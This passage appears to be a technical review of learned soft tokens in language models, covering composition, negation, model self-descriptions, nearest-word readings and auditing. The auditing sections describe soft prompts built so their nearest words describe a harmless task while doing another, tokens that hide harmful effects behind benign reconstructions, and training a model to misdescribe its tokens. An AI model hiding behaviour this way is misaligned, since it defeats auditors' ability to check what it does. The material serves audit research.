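Typical requests for two concepts were "Give me a ~flattery and ~refusal answer" and "Give me an answer which is not ~flattery, but it is ~refusal".

Training on several phrasings raised the score for combining two concepts from 52% to 76%, even though the listed training phrasings never paired two learned tokens. More varied training on a single token apparently makes it easier to combine with another. The tokens trained on several phrasings were also trained for longer, which may have contributed. Some pairs of concepts are hard to satisfy together. For example, a refusal can hardly also be a wrong answer to the question. Hewitt and colleagues give no scores for the same requests in plain English, so it's unclear how much of the shortfall is due to the tokens.

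The hinge loss removed nearly all of this gain on two concepts, although it had seemed harmless on single concepts. It helped on requests with a negation. The reason is unclear, but a developer who wants to combine tokens should test them with and without the hinge loss.

Negating a token with "not" partly suppressed the behaviour, even when the two had never appeared together in training. Tokens trained on one phrasing closed 75% of the gap in other positive phrasings. With "not", they closed 24%, which gives the score of 76%. Training on negated examples reduced the 24% to about 10%.

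However, a score of 100% means only that the model answered as it would have without the token. The model rarely flatters, refuses or writes a single sentence by default, so there was almost nothing for "not" to suppress. A harder test would be to negate something the model does unprompted. Gemma's normal answers in these experiments ran to nearly 800 words, so asking for "not ~long" answers would show whether negation can change default behavior. Subtracting a steering vector can do this. Stolfo and colleagues, for example, used it to keep a model from writing a particular word.

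The effect of a negated token also depends on which answers the developers pair with "not". Here they paired it with normal answers, so "not ~short" would come to mean an answer of ordinary length. In the position paper, where the training data included low-rated answers, a negated request produced a refusal.

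## Can people find out what a learned token means?

People can often get a useful description of a learned token by asking the model, but they have to test the description before relying on it. The words closest to the token's embedding are a poorer guide, and a developer can make them misleading on purpose.

A token's name doesn't determine its effect. The model never processes the letters of the name. It looks up the token's embedding, which the developers could have trained on anything. Someone who reads "Give me a ~short answer" will assume that ~short means a short answer, but the token might also make the model flatter the user, and the prompt would look the same. A name chosen in good faith can also be incomplete, as with a ~german that means "formal German".

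### Asking the model

Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma-3-4B-IT about the tokens they had trained on it, and call its answers self-verbalizations. The training data contain only examples of the behaviour, not definitions of the tokens, so it isn't obvious that the model should be able to describe them. However, earlier researchers had found that models trained on a behaviour, such as making risky bets, become more likely to describe it with a fitting word, such as "risky".

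A model can also make up an answer, so Hewitt and colleagues check each one with a plug-in evaluation:

1. Ask the model for a synonym or a description of the token.
2. Take a prompt that contains the token and put the synonym or description in its place.
3. Measure how strongly the new answers show the concept, on the same scale as for the token.

If the model offers "brief" as a synonym for ~short, the test prompt becomes "Give me a brief answer".

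To get longer descriptions, the researchers asked Gemma twelve questions about each token. They asked it to list synonyms, describe the answers the token calls for, describe the tone of those answers, and give an instruction that would produce them, with three versions of each question. They wrote the first few words of every reply so that Gemma would go along with the question. A second model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, then condensed the replies into one instruction. On average, the tokens themselves had closed 92% of the gap to their training data. The table shows how much of that gap Gemma's synonyms and the condensed descriptions closed.

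| Concept | First synonym | Best synonym | Long description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long text | −1% | 24% | 39% |
| Short text | 36% | 58% | 110% |
| Single sentence | 86% | 86% | 98% |
| Frequent "like" | 2% | 5% | 32% |
| Flattery | 17% | 33% | 100% |
| Refusal | 23% | 44% | 76% |
| Wrong answer | 13% | 24% | 127% |
| Average | 25% | 39% | 83% |

The long descriptions did nearly as well as the tokens on average, but the one for frequent "like" mostly failed. Single synonyms did much worse. The first synonym averaged 25%, but only 15% without the single-sentence token, for which Gemma offered "statement".

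### "Lack" as a synonym for brevity

Hewitt and colleagues got the idea for plug-in evaluation from an odd reply by Gemma. They had trained a token for single-sentence answers and prompted the model for ten synonyms of it. The reply listed words such as "no", "absence" and "lack", with a made-up explanation that the token was Ancient Greek for "not" or "without".

The researchers still tested "lack" by adding "Give me a lack answer" to their questions. This cut Gemma's responses from an average of 42.9 sentences to 15.8, closing about 65% of the gap in length to the training data. It also cut Gemini-2.5-Flash's median response from 37 sentences to 4. When asked for a "lack" recipe for tiramisu, Gemma listed three ingredients and told the user to repeat.

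Hewitt and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, a word that seems unrelated to the token's meaning but produces similar behaviour. The effect depends on which noun is in the request, since "record", another of Gemma's suggestions, left the average at 42.8 sentences. Still, "lack" is a loose synonym. The token itself cut answers to 1.9 sentences, and "statement" cut them to 7.0. "Lack" may not be machine-only either, since a person asked for a "lack answer" might well guess that something should be left out.

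Gemini had never been exposed to the token, so its response to "lack" must come from associations it already had with the word. Gemma and Gemini both come from Google and may share training data, which could explain why they respond to "lack" similarly. Testing models from other companies would better show whether language models in general associate "lack" with brevity.

### Synonyms that describe the starting word

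Many of Gemma's other synonyms are related to the word whose embedding the token started from. Hewitt and colleagues started the token for frequent use of "like" from the embedding of "single", and Gemma's synonyms for it were "solitary", "lone", "isolated", "single" and "alone". The short-text token started from "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". Training apparently changed these embeddings enough to produce the behaviour but left them recognisable as the original words.

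The starting word can also inflate a plug-in score. The first synonym for short text, "exact", closed 36% of the gap, but "accurate", which was chosen because it is unrelated to length, closed 27%. Most of the 36% may therefore not be evidence of what the token learned.

Some synonyms do match what a token was trained to do. The token for long text also started from "accurate", yet Gemma described it as "detailed", "extensive" and "lengthy". These words scored poorly in the plug-in evaluation, and "detailed" made the answers slightly shorter. So a low score doesn't prove that a description is wrong, because a word can describe a behaviour correctly without being an effective way to ask for it.

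Park and colleagues initialized their tokens for Mistral 7B Instruct from the word "general", and the model gave sensible synonyms for them. For ~kidmode, their token for answers that suit schoolchildren, it gave "childlike", "innocent", "uncomplicated" and "simple". For ~short it gave "brief", "momentary", "fleeting" and "succinct", though "momentary" and "fleeting" refer to time rather than length. Park and colleagues did not run a plug-in evaluation on these words.

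When Park and colleagues asked the model what ~kidmode answers are, it sometimes invented words, including "Mutexpoitary" and "Poornessily". It explained the second as making things simple and easy for everyone to understand, which is a fair description of ~kidmode. Park and colleagues think the invented words were failed attempts to write ~kidmode itself. Unlike Hewitt and colleagues, they had not blocked the model from writing the token, but the token had never appeared in an answer during training. If they are right, the invented words carry no extra information about the token's meaning.

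### What the long descriptions measure

The 83% average probably overstates how well Gemma can describe its tokens. Each of the twelve questions also contained the request that triggers the behaviour, such as "Give me a ~flattery answer", so Gemma's replies often showed the behaviour as well as describing it, and Gemini could use both.

For example, Gemma incorrectly described flattery answers as almost robotic and often overly formal. But when it listed synonyms for the flattery token, it also complimented the user, telling them they were simply the best. Gemini's summary instructed the model to open with a warm compliment, and this closed 100% of the gap. Gemini could have inferred this instruction from the compliments alone.

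Hewitt and colleagues suspect that something similar happened with the token for frequent use of "like". Gemma described these answers as focusing on one element at a time, which again fits the starting word "single". But Gemma's replies were full of "like", and Gemini's summary included an instruction to use the word as a filler.

If the summaries depend on such examples, asking about the token may be unnecessary. Someone could instead give Gemini ordinary answers written with and without the token and ask what differs. Hewitt and colleagues did not compare the two approaches.

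A high plug-in score doesn't guarantee an accurate description either. For the wrong-answer token, the training instruction was to give incorrect answers. Gemini's summary was an instruction to reply with a random word or a string of characters, avoid complete sentences and sometimes refuse. This summary closed 127% of the gap, more than the token did, because nonsense also counts as a wrong answer. But someone who read it would expect obvious nonsense and might not watch for a normal-looking answer with a false fact.

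Another check is to repeat the procedure without the token. *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026) did this with a soft prompt for finding objects in images. The model described the objects with the soft prompt active, and the researchers condensed its descriptions into a written prompt. That written prompt scored 12.5 on a standard accuracy measure for object detection, and one produced without the soft prompt scored 12.2. Nearly all of the result therefore came from describing the images, though the soft prompt added 4.1 points on aerial images.

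Hewitt and colleagues asked Gemma nearly the same questions without the token, but they gave both sets of replies to Gemini and report no separate score for the replies without the token. The missing score probably matters little for flattery or refusal, which Gemma rarely shows by default. It would matter more for a subtle behaviour that the model already shows to some extent.

### Reading the nearest words

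Anyone with the embedding table can also look for the vocabulary entries closest to the learned token, usually by cosine similarity. Radevski and colleagues did this for tokens distilled from written instructions on Qwen3-8B and Llama 3 8B. The nearest entry to each language token was the name of that language, with a similarity of 0.44 to 0.52. Length tokens were closest to numbers that matched their limits, such as "50" and "70". The composition token, ~and, had no meaningful neighbours, with highest similarities of about 0.09 to 0.10. For comparison, the closest of 150,000 random vectors in 4,096 dimensions would typically have a similarity of about 0.07.

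Even the successful readings explain only part of a token. When a token has a cosine similarity of 0.5 with the direction of the word "French", that direction accounts for only a quarter of the token's squared length.

Each behaviour token started from the words of its instruction, so the French token was close to "French" before training began. The ~and token started from zero, and training penalised it for resembling the behaviour tokens. Radevski and colleagues point out that these differences explain both results. A language token's nearest word may therefore reflect where its training started rather than what it learned.

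Akar tested whether the nearest words have the same effect as the soft tokens. At a steering strength of 1, his soft tokens had made two small models answer in German on nearly every prompt. When he replaced each token with its nearest vocabulary entry, he got no German answers. *Towards Interpretable Soft Prompts* (2025) describes the same failure for soft prompts in general. Their nearest words are gibberish, and using those words instead loses all of the improvement. One possible reason is that a model's original training uses only vocabulary embeddings, so its behaviour in the space between them may be very irregular.

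Gibberish at least warns the reader that something is wrong. Khashabi, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Prompt Waywardness*, showed that the nearest words can also form a clear sentence about the wrong task. They trained soft prompts for five text-classification tasks, mostly on GPT-2 Large, with a loss that had two aims:

L = task loss + γ × ‖p − e‖² / n

Here p is the soft prompt, e the embeddings of a text the researchers chose, and n the number of tokens. The first term improves the prompt's performance on the task. The second term keeps the prompt close to the chosen text, and γ, usually 0.01, sets this term's weight. Training started from the chosen text's embeddings.

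The researchers used 62 texts, including instructions for other tasks and random sentences. On average, the nearest words had an overlap of about 94% with the chosen text, and accuracy fell by less than 2% compared with prompts trained without the second aim. With one prompt, the model sorted news articles by topic with 89% accuracy, although the prompt's nearest words were an instruction to draw a conclusion from two facts. With another, whose nearest words were a line of computer code, the model rated film reviews as well as it did with an ordinary soft prompt. Prompts tied to a correct description of the task did no better than prompts tied to irrelevant text.

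Khashabi and colleagues explain this by pointing out that each word is the nearest word to infinitely many vectors in the embedding space. The layers above the input can respond very differently to these vectors, so vectors close to any word can produce many different behaviours.

These prompts were deliberately deceptive, so the experiment doesn't show how often ordinary training misleads people. It's also unclear how well the result applies to a single token. With texts of only four tokens, the overlap fell below 60%, probably because such a short prompt has too little freedom to both match the text and perform the task. But the loss of accuracy shrank from 1.2% in the smallest GPT-2 model to 0.2% in the largest, and current models are much larger. A developer who wants to deceive people with one token would also only have to keep it close to one harmless word.

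### Training a model to translate soft prompts

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, trained a separate model to turn soft prompts into text. They first trained 20-token soft prompts for 539 language tasks on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then fine-tuned a copy of the same model with LoRA to read a soft prompt and write a description of its task. They tested this copy on 96 other tasks.

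As in plug-in evaluation, they used the descriptions as prompts and measured how closely the outputs matched the correct ones. They measured this with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share. For each task, they generated ten descriptions and chose the one that worked best on the training examples. The soft prompts scored about 0.7 and the descriptions 0.22, so the descriptions retained roughly 32% of the soft prompts' performance. Descriptions from InSPEcT, an earlier method that copies a soft prompt's activations into a prompt asking for a description, retained 13%.

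The 32% understates how well the translator works. The original human-written task descriptions scored only about 0.2 on the training tasks. Most of the shortfall probably comes from details a short description can't convey, such as the exact form of the expected answer. A quarter of the translator's descriptions did at least as well as the original ones, and 84% did at least as well as a generic prompt with no task information.

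The translator's mistakes are harder to spot than InSPEcT's, which often look like broken text. Given a soft prompt for rating film reviews from terrible to great, the translator wrote a fluent instruction to label sentences as invitations, requests to retweet or information. Nothing in that instruction looks wrong, so someone would have to test it to discover the mistake.

Kongsomjit and colleagues also point out that their translator describes the task but not how the soft prompt solves it, because the training descriptions covered only the task. A description might correctly state that a prompt sorts reviews into positive and negative, but not which features of a review determine the label. Since soft prompts don't normally transfer between models, each base model needs its own translator. Building one took about three days on a single graphics processor. A translator for single learned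 tokens would also need its own training data, preferably including tokens with misleading names.

The descriptions worked at least as well on GPT-4o-mini, a model from another company, as on Llama. This suggests that they convey their meaning in ordinary language, but it isn't proof, because "lack" also carried over from Gemma to Gemini.

### Auditing a system that uses learned tokens

A written prompt is the easiest of the three to audit. Anyone can read "Answer in German, in under 50 words" and check whether the model does it. Reading isn't always enough, because ordinary words such as "lack" can have effects people wouldn't predict, and some of Akar's suffixes were gibberish made of ordinary vocabulary tokens. But a reviewer is more likely to notice gibberish than a learned token with a sensible name.

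A steering vector is harder to notice than a learned token because it does not appear in the transcript. Once auditors have the vector, they can examine it in some of the same ways as a token, such as checking which words it makes more likely, as Stolfo and colleagues did. The examples used to make a vector or token show what its developers were aiming for, if the developers' records are honest and complete.

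A transcript shows that someone used a learned token, and where, but not what the token does. The token's main advantage for an auditor is that the rest of the model stays frozen. The auditor can run the same questions with and without the token, and any consistent difference must come from the token and the words around it. An auditor can make the same comparison for a steering vector, but only with software that can switch it on and off.

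Such tests find common behaviours far more easily than rare ones. If a token causes harm in one request in a thousand, 100 test questions have about a 10% chance of including such a case, and reaching 95% takes about 3,000. Khashabi and colleagues give the example of a soft prompt that ranks job applicants and discriminates against a minority. Its seller shows customers the nearest words, which describe a fair ranking. The customers try a few applications, but none are from that minority, so they don't notice the discrimination.

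A single embedding can hold enough information to produce hidden behaviour of this kind. Dong and colleagues' single tokens kept most of the effect of a prompt of more than 1,500 tokens. An auditor could use their helper token, which makes the model write out the original prompt, to read an honestly trained token. But reconstruction and behaviour have separate losses, so a developer might train a token that decodes to a harmless prompt but has the effect of a harmful one. Dong and colleagues did not test this.

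Developers may also be able to influence what a model says about a token. Africa and Holmes found that training on questions about a concept taught the model to recognise the concept under the token's name. Training on false answers to such questions might teach the model to misdescribe the token. Self-verbalization is therefore more useful for finding a developer's mistakes than for catching a dishonest developer.

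For a stronger check, auditors could ask for the training examples, the starting word and the loss, then train their own token and compare its effects with the original's. This is practical for small models, since Park and colleagues needed less than an hour for each pass through their data. If the two tokens behave differently on many questions, the developer's account is probably incomplete, but a rare hidden behaviour is still possible even if they behave alike.

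Auditors also need to know which embedding a transcript refers to. If an operator retrained ~short and kept the name, the token would look the same in old and new transcripts even though its embedding had changed. An embedding for a model of Qwen3-8B's width takes about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so operators could easily save every version and record which one each conversation used.
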